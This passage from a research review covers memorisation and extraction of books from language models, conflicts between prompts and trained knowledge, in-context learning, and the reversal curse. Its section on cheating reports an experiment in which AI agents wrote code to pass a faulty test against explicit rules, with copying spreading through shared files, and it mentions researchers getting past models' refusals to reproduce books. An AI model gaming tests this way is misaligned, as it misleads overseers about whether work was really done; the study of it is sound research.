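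A near-verbatim measure also counts continuations within a few edits of the target, where an edit replaces, inserts or deletes one token. In the *Gatsby* example, the version with the ellipsis had a probability of 14.8% and another close match had 6.7%, so the near-verbatim probability was at least 36%.

Calculating the exact total is impractical because, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion different suffixes are within two replacements of a 50-token target. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues instead search for the most probable continuations and add up the probabilities of those close enough to the target, which gives a lower bound on the total (*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, 2026). For OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, 1.42% of the Wikipedia passages tested counted as extracted with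 exact matching and 2.57% with near-verbatim matching. For some passages in their experiments, the switch to near-verbatim matching raised the probability of extraction from zero to more than 85%.

### Two hundred books and 14 open-weight models

Earlier studies mostly reported an average over random passages from the training data. Copyright law deals with particular works, so in their 2025 study Cooper and colleagues measured one book at a time. They began a new 100-token test every ten characters, or about 27,000 overlapping tests for *The Great Gatsby*. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one suffix that the model generates with more than a chosen probability.

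The researchers tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights are public. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers have used for training. The researchers picked 100 of the books at random and chose the rest to include both popular and obscure titles.

Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books, but there were extreme exceptions. Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model with 70 billion weights, had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3 but practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. The table compares its coverage of two other novels with that of two older models also trained on Books3.

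| Model | Book | Suffixes at 1% or more | At 10% or more | At 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
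| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Each coverage test supplies 50 tokens of the real text, so high coverage does not show that a model can recite a whole book. Cooper and colleagues therefore gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of *Harry Potter* and had it continue from its own output. Apart from chapter headings, which the researchers inserted, the context soon contained only text the model had written. The model produced a near-exact copy of the whole 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Almost all the information about the text must have come from the weights.

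The researchers checked whether their method could mistake predictable prose for memorised prose by running it on books that the models could not have memorised. For a novel published in 2025, after Llama's training, every suffix had a probability below 10⁻¹⁵, except in the copyright notice and some popular quotations. That is less than a trillionth of their 0.1% threshold. They also ran the method on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* with Phi 4, a Microsoft model that did not train on whole copyrighted books. Phi 4 reproduced only famous quotations in the book, including passages from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

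### Commercial models

Companies that sell access to a model usually keep its weights and training data private, and users cannot see the probability of each token. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, therefore had to compare generated text with the books. They counted only near-verbatim passages with at least 100 matching words, in the same order as in the book. Passages that long are very unlikely to match by chance, so they are evidence that the text was in the training data.

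The researchers tested four models on 13 books in August and September 2025. They first had to overcome some models' refusals to reproduce the text. The table gives their best results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Share of the book reproduced | Longest passage, in words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 |
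| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 |

The settings differed between models, so these figures do not rank the models by how much they had memorised. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its low score may reflect the refusal more than the contents of its weights. Across all the books, most attempts recovered 10% or less, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more than 94% of four books, two of them still in copyright. When the models did not reproduce the original text, they often wrote new text with the book's characters and plot. This shows some use of stored material in other forms but does not count as extraction.

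As a control, Ahmed and colleagues used *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published on July 31, 2025, months after the latest training cutoff among the four models. None of the models could continue its opening. They also failed with *The Duchess War*, a 2012 romance novel in Books3, so failing to continue a book does not show that it was missing from the training data. The length of the passages that did match is stronger evidence of memorisation.

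Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that fine-tuning three large models on Haruki Murakami's novels made them reproduce text from books by more than 30 other authors. Those books were not in the fine-tuning data, so the models must have memorised any genuine matches earlier. The longest single passages were more than 460 words long.

Liu and colleagues' headline figure, up to 85–90% of a book, is less secure. It includes every match of five words or more. In the tests on other authors' books, 77% of the counted words came from matches of five to nine words, and only 6% from matches of at least 50. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) argues that five words can easily match by coincidence, or because the prompt supplied some of them. The usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words.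 Cooper also objects that Liu and colleagues ran no tests on books published after the models' training. GPT-4o still scored 19% on *The Handmaid's Tale* after fine-tuning on artificial stories, although its longest match was only 18 words.

This criticism does not apply to the long passages, which Cooper accepts as genuine. When Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, matches of more than 50 words covered 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*. The study is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning can make models reproduce memorised text by unrelated authors, but it is not a reliable measure of how much of each book the models had memorised.

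### Repetition, model size and prefix length

According to Liu and colleagues, Carlini and colleagues showed in 2022 that larger models memorise more, and that memorisation increases the more often a passage appears in the training data. Cooper and colleagues report that the same study also found that longer prefixes make more passages extractable.

The tests on 200 books broadly fit this account. In Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, the seven largest models, which came from different companies, had all memorised the same two regions. Both regions contain quotations that appear many times on the web. Larger models generally memorised more, but there were exceptions. At the 50% level, for example, Pythia 12B covered slightly more of *Sandman Slim* than Llama 3.1 70B did.

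Model size and the repetition of famous lines only partly explain how much of a book a model memorises. Llama 3.1 70B had 49% coverage of *The Alchemist*, compared with 4% for a DeepSeek model and 6% for a Qwen model of similar size. Newer Llama models also tended to memorise more than older ones of about the same size. Developers' choices of training data and how often to repeat it probably matter a great deal, but few developers publish enough detail to check this.

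Repetition and model size affect what the weights store, but a longer prefix only changes how much of it a test can find. When Cooper and colleagues lengthened the prefix from 50 tokens to 800, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80%, with the same weights. A low score with a short prefix is therefore weak evidence that the weights don't contain a passage.

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) examines why models memorise some passages only after many repetitions and others after a few. The study used Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from many points in training. It compared memorised sequences that occurred more than five times in the training data with those that occurred five times or fewer, and with similar sequences that the models had not memorised.

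In the version with a billion weights, the loss on the often-repeated sequences fell below that of the comparison group within 256 training steps. For the rarer sequences, this took about 1,000 steps, still less than 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model's first choice was the correct next token more than 80% of the time in memorised sequences, almost twice the rate in the comparison groups. The model's performance on a basic grammar test was still improving until about then, so memorisation began before the model had finished learning the general patterns of English.

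A training step that lowers the loss on some text may also raise or lower it on other text. Eichin and colleagues estimated these side effects at each saved copy of the model. Training on other text tended to undo the memorisation of the often-repeated sequences, so the model needed further repetitions to restore it. Other text had little effect on the rare sequences, and a few occurrences could be enough for the model to memorise them.

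This explains how a model can retain a passage it has rarely seen, but not why a particular passage escapes interference. The evidence comes from only 32 sequences in each group, and the researchers simulated the training steps because the original ones were not fully available. However, changing a small set of weights that their analysis had identified as important removed the memorisation from the finished model.

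The text before the prefix can also matter. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion weights on 50,000 random passages of web text. They put a related document, an unrelated document or nothing before each prefix. They counted a 32-token suffix as exposed if the model gave its tokens an average probability of at least 61%, so the whole suffix could have a probability as low as one in nine million.

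Most exposed passages stayed exposed whatever text came before them. Nearly all of those that changed status were close to the threshold. Adding a document sometimes revealed a passage but more often hid one. Related documents tended to suppress the memorised text more than unrelated ones, particularly with short prefixes. With longer prefixes, the surrounding text made less difference. For Llama 3 8B, the number of passages exposed in at least one condition rose from 318 with a 32-token prefix to 858 with a 128-token prefix.

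### How much a model can store

Morris and colleagues measured models' total capacity by training small transformers on random tokens. Random tokens contain no patterns to learn, so any improvement in predicting the training sequences must come from storing them.

Each token was one of 2,048 possibilities, which is 11 bits of information, and each sequence had 64 tokens, or 704 bits. Suppose a trained model gives every correct token in a sequence a probability of 1/2. Someone who has the model needs only one further bit per token to reconstruct the sequence, or 64 in all. The other 640 bits must be in the weights. In general, the amount stored is

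bits stored = (number of tokens × log₂ 2,048) − Σ −log₂ p(correct token)

As Morris and colleagues enlarged the training set, the total amount memorised rose and then levelled off. The plateau was proportional to the number of weights, at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per weight, so most of the extra precision was not used for memorisation.

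Other estimates are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of about 2 bits per weight, which they obtained with artificial facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapted Morris and colleagues' test to random labels and found about 0.8 bits per weight in its own small transformers. The figure evidently depends on the type of model, the data and the training. It is uncertain how well these values carry over to models thousands of times larger.

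Even the highest of these estimates leaves room for only a tiny part of a modern training set. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it can store 28.8 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits per training token. If we assume, for illustration, that an average token contains 3 bits that cannot be predicted from general knowledge of the language, the model could memorise at most 0.06% of its training text, and doing so would use all its capacity. At 0.8 bits per weight, the limit would be 0.014%.

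The same arithmetic shows why a model can still contain whole books. *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* has slightly more than 100,000 tokens. At 3 bits each, that is about 300,000 bits, which would fill some 83,000 weights. A model with 70 billion weights could hold about 840,000 books of that length if it stored nothing else. A model therefore has room to memorise a particular book, even though it can't memorise most of its training data.

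### Predictable text and memorised text

A model can also produce a passage from its training data by generalising, without having memorised it. Morris and colleagues trained models on deduplicated web text and tried to extract both training passages and passages the models had never seen. As the training set grew, the extraction rate for training passages fell until it nearly matched the rate for unseen ones. For the largest training sets, generalisation could account for all the successful extractions.

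Exact reproduction is therefore not enough to prove memorisation. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) accept this in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* and propose measuring how predictable similar text is to the same model. They show why this is needed using an earlier extraction method, which searches for a short prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence. The method worked for a famous saying by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also for a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

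To test for memorisation, the researchers match passages from the training data with passages of the same kind that the model did not train on. They score both sets in the same way and choose an acceptable false positive rate. With 5,000 unseen passages and a rate of 0.1%, the threshold is the fifth-highest score among the unseen passages. A training passage counts as memorised only if it scores higher. Because the threshold comes from unseen passages, it allows for stock phrases, copying from the prompt and anything else that makes both kinds of text equally easy to produce.

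Cooper and colleagues applied this to OLMo 2 32B, using Wikipedia entries from before and after the end of its training data. With ten-token suffixes, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages exactly, but the false-positive rate was 1.84%, about a quarter of the apparent memorisation. With 50-token suffixes, it reproduced 0.74% and the false-positive rate was at most 0.04%, so nearly all of the matches were evidence of memorisation. This supports the usual 50-token minimum and the criticism of five-word matches.

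For individual books, the researchers paired a title from Llama 3.1's training data with a later book by the same author, such as *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, published in 2025. They removed the later book's quotations of older works, such as lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", because the model could have memorised those from elsewhere. They then used the highest probability of any remaining suffix as the threshold for the earlier book.

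For Llama 3.1 70B, these thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. The 0.1% threshold used in the 2025 study was therefore far stricter than necessary. With the new thresholds, the model's coverage was 31.3% for *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 53.3% for *The Hunger Games* and 68.5% for *The Da Vinci Code*. The model had memorised almost none of a fourth book, *Killer Instinct*.

The comparison depends on how closely the two books match. A single later book may happen to be less predictable than the earlier one, and unlike the Wikipedia test, this comparison has no known rate of false positives. For some authors, such as Arthur Conan Doyle, no match is possible because they are dead and will not write a later book. But the results for the first three books do not depend on a precise threshold. When Cooper and colleagues required probabilities 100,000 times higher, coverage of *The Da Vinci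 Code* was still 55.6%.

These results are compatible with those of Morris and colleagues. The matched test also shows no memorisation if a model reproduces training passages no more often than unseen ones. Morris and colleagues had removed repeated text and averaged over ordinary web passages, whereas text from popular books may occur many times in the training data.

At very low thresholds, a passage can also count as memorised even though extracting it is impractical. A suffix with a probability of 10⁻²¹ may be far more likely than comparable unseen text, but a 95% chance of sampling it at least once would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. At a thousand attempts per second, that is nearly seven times the age of the universe. With a more realistic limit of 100,000 attempts per passage, Cooper and colleagues could expect to extract 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, or 18.7% including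 near-verbatim matches.

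## Prompts that contradict what the model learned in training

In the extraction tests, the prefix and the weights both made the same words more likely. To see how much a model relies on its context versus its weights, researchers create conflicts between the two. They either put wrong labels on the examples in a prompt or add a passage that contradicts a fact from the training data.

### Random and flipped labels

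A prompt might contain several film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by an unlabelled one. If a researcher assigns the labels at random, the examples still show what sort of text to expect and which answers are possible, but not which reviews are positive. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) found that random labels barely reduced accuracy on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks across 12 models, including GPT-3. The result suggested that examples mainly help a model recognise a task it has already learned, one of the two possibilities that Brown and colleagues had left open.

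In a harder test, researchers swap the labels consistently, so that every positive review is labelled "negative", and count the swapped label as correct. A model that keeps to the usual meanings will get almost everything wrong. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises experiments of this kind that Wei and colleagues published in 2023. Small models kept to the usual meanings, while larger ones could adopt the reversed labels given enough examples. Instruction tuning, a form of post-training on requests and good responses, made models better at learning arbitrary labels but worse at reversing familiar ones.

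These results are compatible if models treat labels as evidence. When a task has two possible labels, assigning them at random gives about half the examples the correct label. The correct labels support the usual rule about as much as the wrong ones support the reversed rule, so the model falls back on its prior from training. When the labels are consistently flipped, they are all evidence against the usual rule. High accuracy with random labels therefore doesn't show that a model ignores labels.

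Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, tested seven models with between 1 and 1.5 billion weights, three of them ordinary transformers. Unlike Min and colleagues, they found that accuracy depended strongly on the share of correct labels. When no more than a quarter were correct, adding examples lowered the models' accuracy. When the labels were consistently flipped, all seven models learned the reversed task to some extent, so this ability is not confined to large models.

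### Passages that contradict a known fact

Published estimates of how often models accept a false passage differ widely. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues took passages containing the answer to a question and replaced the answer with another name. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports that the models in that study kept the answer they learned in training about 47% of the time, so they followed the altered passage at most about 53% of the time. In 2024, Jian Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support a false answer, and models followed these about 96% of the time, a difference of at least 43 points.

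Jeripity Venkata's explanation is that swapping a single name leaves a passage full of details that still fit the original answer, whereas a newly written passage is coherent. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) provide direct evidence that the quality of the passage matters. They tested 31 open models with false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then with fluent passages of about 120 tokens making the same claims. The longer passages increased the share of false answers in every model, by 1 to 57 points, with a median of 19.

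Coherence is probably only part of the explanation. In Jeripity Venkata's own experiment, the false information was one bare sentence, and recent models still accepted it almost every time. The experiment used 450 questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer when the sentence came directly before the question, when the model had already answered the question earlier in the conversation, and when the prompt told it to use its own knowledge.

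| Model | False sentence alone | After its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

The last column comes from 100 of the questions. When the prompt instead told the models to use only the document, all five gave the false answer every time. The instruction made a bigger difference than anything else in the experiment, so a published rate of context-following may depend as much on the prompt's instructions as on the model.

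The middle column is harder to interpret. The prompt in that condition also included a statement that a new source disagreed, so the drop may not be due to the earlier answer alone. About a quarter of DeepSeek's replies gave neither answer. Without any false sentence, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so in many cases they had no correct answer to keep.

The models followed false sentences less often when the subject was better known. After giving its own answer, GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer in the prompt for 94.6% of the most obscure subjects but only 71.0% of the most famous, as measured by Wikipedia page views. For Llama 4 Maverick, the figures were 84.6% and 53.8%. In Jeripity Venkata's regression on these results, a tenfold increase in page views multiplied Claude's odds of following the false sentence by about 0.4. The Bayesian account would predict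 this if models have stronger priors for facts that appear more often in training.

Fouilhé and colleagues found the effect of frequency in only 17 of their 31 models. They used how common a country's name is as a stand-in for how often it appears in the training data. The two largest Qwen3 models did not show the effect, perhaps because their 36 trillion training tokens were enough for them to learn the capitals of even rarely mentioned countries thoroughly.

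In the keynote *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2025) reported that context was less likely to override facts that change regularly than facts that never change. This is a problem for search-based assistants, because changing facts most need updating. In Jeripity Venkata's data, how often people had edited a subject's Wikidata entry made no difference, but most of those facts were stable. Augenstein also cautioned that artificial tests exaggerate how often models reject context, and that documents retrieved by real searches seldom contradict what a model knows.

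### Wording, repetition and position

Small changes to a prompt can reverse a result. When Fouilhé and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B a false statement about a country's capital, followed by a question and "A:", the model chose the true capital 0.0% of the time. When they instead ended the prompt with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" (or the equivalent for another country), it chose the true capital 95.0% of the time. This may be because "of course" usually introduces common knowledge, which makes the well-known fact the most likely continuation. The false statement was the same in both prompts, so neither percentage measures a fixed tendency of the model to follow its context.

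The wording of a false claim also affects whether models accept it. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested 18 open models on 3,462 false claims, each worded in 19 ways. They counted a model as accepting a claim only if it both affirmed the false answer and denied the true one. Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" were especially persuasive, as were formal language, appeals to authority and the tone adults use with children. Hedged claims, counterfactuals and reports of someone else's belief were among the least persuasive. Some of this sensitivity is reasonable, since "My brother believes the capital of France is London" doesn't commit the speaker to the claim, and a counterfactual doesn't assert it.

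Larger models tended to follow false statements less in studies by Du and colleagues and by Fouilhé and colleagues, although the trend varied between model families. In the flipped-label experiments, larger models were better at overriding what they had learned, but those prompts contained many consistent examples, whereas a single false sentence is weak evidence against a well-known fact. Larger models also know more. Some of the smallest models in Fouilhé and colleagues' study could not name any of the authors in a set of questions about books, even without a false statement in the prompt, so they had not learned an answer that they could give instead.

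Models generally follow the context more when it contains more evidence, even if the extra evidence is uninformative. When the prompt stated the false capital twice instead of once, every Pythia model preferred it in 85% to 97% of cases. An identical second sentence adds almost no information, so an ideal predictor should barely change its answer. The Pythia models made the same kind of mistake as a predictor that treats related period words as independent. Relying more on the context is easier to justify when the passages are separate. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2022 study by Chen and colleagues in which models given 50 to 100 passages relied on memorised answers less than 3.6% of the time.

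The position of a false statement in the prompt also affects the answer, but the direction of the effect varies between models. Fouilhé and colleagues added 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells to the prompt. Pythia 2.8B chose the false capital 92.5% of the time when this text separated the false statement from the question, and 40.7% of the time when the false statement came immediately before the question. A simple preference for recent text would have produced the opposite result. In several Qwen3 and Ministral models, however, putting the text between the statement and the question made the false answer less common, by up to 39 points.

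The evidence for a position effect is clearer when passages in the prompt contradict each other. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had seven models summarise conflicting passages. They estimated each passage's influence by adding it to different combinations of the others and measuring how much this raised the probability of the finished summary. In one task, each prompt had about three passages describing different people or things with the same name. Equal treatment would give each passage about a third of the influence, but the first passage had 69% in Llama 3.1 8B's summaries. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also used the passages unevenly.

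### Learning curves over many examples

Most of these experiments compare a few fixed prompts. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured how a model's answers change as the number of contrary examples grows. They gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of a persona, the character or kind of speaker whose text a model is producing. One persona held that life has no meaning, and others had harmful traits such as narcissism. Each example asked whether the model would say a certain statement and gave the persona's answer, yes or no. The researchers then measured the probability of the persona's answer to a new question:

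p(persona's answer) = σ(b + γN^(1−α))

N is the number of examples. The constant b is the prior, the log odds of the persona before any examples, and γ sets how much the examples count. As before, σ turns log odds into a probability.

Each example is evidence for the persona over the model's usual character, so an ideal predictor's log odds for the persona would rise in proportion to N, the number of examples. The exponent 1 − α makes the log odds rise more slowly, as it does in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, where N counted training steps.

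To illustrate the shape of the curve with invented values, suppose b = −4 (odds of about 55 to 1 against the persona), γ = 1 and α = 0.5.

| Examples | Log odds | Probability of the persona's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% |
| 36 | 2 | 88% |
| 64 | 4 | 98% |

Plotted against N^(1−α), this is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The persona becomes more likely than not when N passes

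N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

which is 4² = 16 here. If b were −8, N* would be 64. Doubling the log odds against a persona therefore quadruples the number of examples needed, whereas for an ideal predictor it would only double it. The formula also implies that a few examples can appear to have almost no effect on a model that would change its behaviour completely after a few dozen more.

Bigelow and colleagues also changed the model's internal activations, a method called activation steering. They averaged the activations for answers that matched the persona, subtracted the average for answers that did not, and added a multiple m of the difference as the model ran. Within a moderate range, this shifted the log odds in proportion to m, as if it had changed the prior. In the invented example, steering that added 2 to the log odds would reduce N* from 16 to 4. Very strong steering broke the pattern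 and pushed the answers towards chance.

Across the five personas, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with Llama's measured probabilities. The results were similar for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B, although the 70B model needed far fewer examples. The formula also worked for flipped labels, with a correlation of 0.96 in a test on sentences from financial news. Reversing the labels took substantially more examples than adopting a persona.

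The researchers made these predictions for steering strengths they had left out of the fit, but they fitted the constants separately for each persona, using results from the same range of N. The study therefore doesn't show that the formula can predict the curve for a new persona, or that results from a few short prompts can predict what happens with many more examples. The formula also describes averages over 100 random sets of examples, not the response to a particular prompt.

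### What examples do and do not teach

A learning curve shows how quickly examples change a model's answers, but not what the model has learned from them. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025), a much larger study, tested four models on nine artificial tasks with up to 100 examples in the prompt. The tasks included checking whether a binary string has an even number of zeros and whether a series of moves solves a maze. All nine tasks used as little ordinary language as possible, so that the models had to work from the prompt. Each model made 1.89 million predictions.

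Accuracy rose with the number of examples and was highest, on average, with 50 to 100. De Wynter also replaced the words of the instructions with random ones. This greatly reduced accuracy when there were few examples, but with many, the nonsense instructions worked about as well as the real ones. The Bayesian formula would explain this, because the instruction contributes only one factor to the probability of an answer and each example contributes another, so enough examples can outweigh the instruction.

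The examples did not give the models a general ability to solve similar problems. Their best average accuracy was 94% for finding a fixed pattern in a string but only 63% for checking maze solutions, although a simple machine with a fixed amount of memory can do either task. Accuracy reached just 16% for calculating the final balance of a vending machine, and more examples hardly helped. On the even-zeros task, a small conventional neural network scored 95% and the language models 80%, but the network had trained on 2,000 examples.

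Accuracy also fell when the test cases came from a different distribution than the examples, for instance when the mazes were a different size. The decline was small on average but steepest with chain-of-thought prompts, whose examples include intermediate steps, even though these prompts gave the best results on several tasks. De Wynter concluded that in-context learning does count as learning but is fragile.

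This conclusion applies to the models in the study, which were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE. De Wynter excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and expected them to do better. De Wynter marked answers in the wrong format as incorrect, so part of the improvement came from learning the format.

Other evidence shows that models can learn something new from a prompt. In *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025), every Pythia model with more than 400 million weights was almost perfect at a pattern task that used sequences of randomly chosen tokens, which the models could not have memorised from ordinary text. Induction heads also work on unfamiliar tokens, but a model can have such a mechanism and still be unable to learn some simple rules from examples.

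### Cheating that spreads through the context

Context can also override a model's usual behaviour, including whether it follows explicit rules. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks). Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade code written just to pass the tests and told agents to report if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote such code to pass the faulty test.

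Fourteen of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file showing their teammates' code and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Among agents that could see an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that could see only honest work.

Results from other models show that the effect of the same context depends heavily on the weights. With no cheats in the file, 9% of GPT-4.1 agents and 17% of gpt-5.6-terra agents cheated. One accepted cheat raised these figures to 86% and 58%, and three raised them to 94% and 68%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

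An accepted cheat could influence an agent either by showing that cheating is allowed or by showing how to do it. Vaid found evidence for both. A sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests led 30 of 68 agents to cheat without seeing any teammate's code, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. When agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat, the share copying it fell only from 96% to 68%, which suggests that a working method was useful to them even without approval. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too.

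Warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. When the file showed a cheat but not whether it had passed, a message from an honest teammate reduced the number of agents who cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. Once the file listed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, where each could see the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the networks' second problem.

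In a smaller experiment, whether cheating carried over from one problem to the next depended on what remained in the context. Agents solved two problems in a row, with no teammates' code available for the second. When both problems were in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most of the effect disappeared without the original conversation, even though the weights were the same.

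## The same fact placed in the prompt and trained into the weights

To test whether a model can do as much with a fact in its weights as with the same fact in its context, researchers invent facts, supply them either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, and ask the same questions in both cases. Prompts that contradict the training data don't test this, because the model's answer shows only which of the two had more influence.

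### The reversal curse

The best-known difference concerns the order in which a sentence presents a fact. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on short statements about fictitious people. In one group of 30 facts, the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In another group of 30, the description always came first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. Another 30 facts appeared in both orders, so the model could learn that such statements are reversible.

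| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order | Reverse order, with the statement in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% | 100% |

After fine-tuning, when the model was given a description from the name-first group, it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the data. More data did not help a smaller GPT-3 model, and Llama models failed in the same way.

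Berglund and colleagues also tested real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parents it had named, it could identify the child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This evidence is weaker, because outsiders don't know how often GPT-4's training data stated these facts in each order.

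### Why training works in one direction

For the text "A is B", the loss adds up three terms:

−log p(A) − log p(is | A) − log p(B | A is)

Training on text in which A comes before B makes B more probable after A. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) attributes the asymmetry to the training loss, which has no term for the probability of A after B. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the update may add information about B to the network's representation of A. Adding information about A to the representation of B would also make sense, but it would not help the model predict B after A.

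The laws of probability also allow a model to give "A is B" and "B is A" any two probabilities, because they are different strings. The two are connected by a regularity in how people write, which the model would have to learn to apply to facts stored in its weights.

If the statement is in the prompt, both names are in the context when the model answers. Attention can link the B in the question to the B in the statement and retrieve the A beside it, whichever name comes first in the statement.

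*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the problem in a one-layer transformer. The relevant weights form a table with a column for each name in the input and a row for each possible answer. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" raises the entry in Alice's column and Bob's row. Correctly answering who Bob's wife is depends on a different entry, in Bob's column and Alice's row. Training leaves that entry equal to the entries for all the other wives in Bob's column, so the model can only guess.

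Ma and colleagues then added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which contain no information about who married whom. A simplified table for one couple shows why these help:

| | Input: Alice | Input: Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Output: Alice | 1 | x |
| Output: Bob | 1 | 1 |

The training sentences fix the three 1s but leave x undetermined. In this model, gradient descent favours the table with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the table's singular values. This norm tends to be low when the table's columns resemble each other. It is √5, or about 2.24, when x is 0, and reaches its minimum of 2 when x is 1. The smallest-norm table that fits the training sentences therefore also contains the reversed fact. Without the added sentences, the smallest-norm table has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

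The full proof constrains differences between scores instead of individual entries. In a pretrained language model with a billion weights, adding such sentences to the fine-tuning data raised the success rate on reversed questions from near zero to as much as 50%.

### Invented facts by both routes

Berglund and colleagues' in-context test was easier than their fine-tuning test in one respect, because the prompt contained only the relevant statement and the model did not have to find it among many. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made a fairer and broader comparison in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or put the set in its prompt. They put in the whole set except when it was one of the largest, when they used only an eighth of the documents because the documents overlapped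 and longer prompts made the model less accurate. They scored the model on whether it gave the correct answer a higher probability than the other possible answers.

They used four sets of facts:

- Berglund and colleagues' fictitious celebrities.
- A hundred comparisons between nonsense things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The test was whether glon are less or more dangerous than femp.
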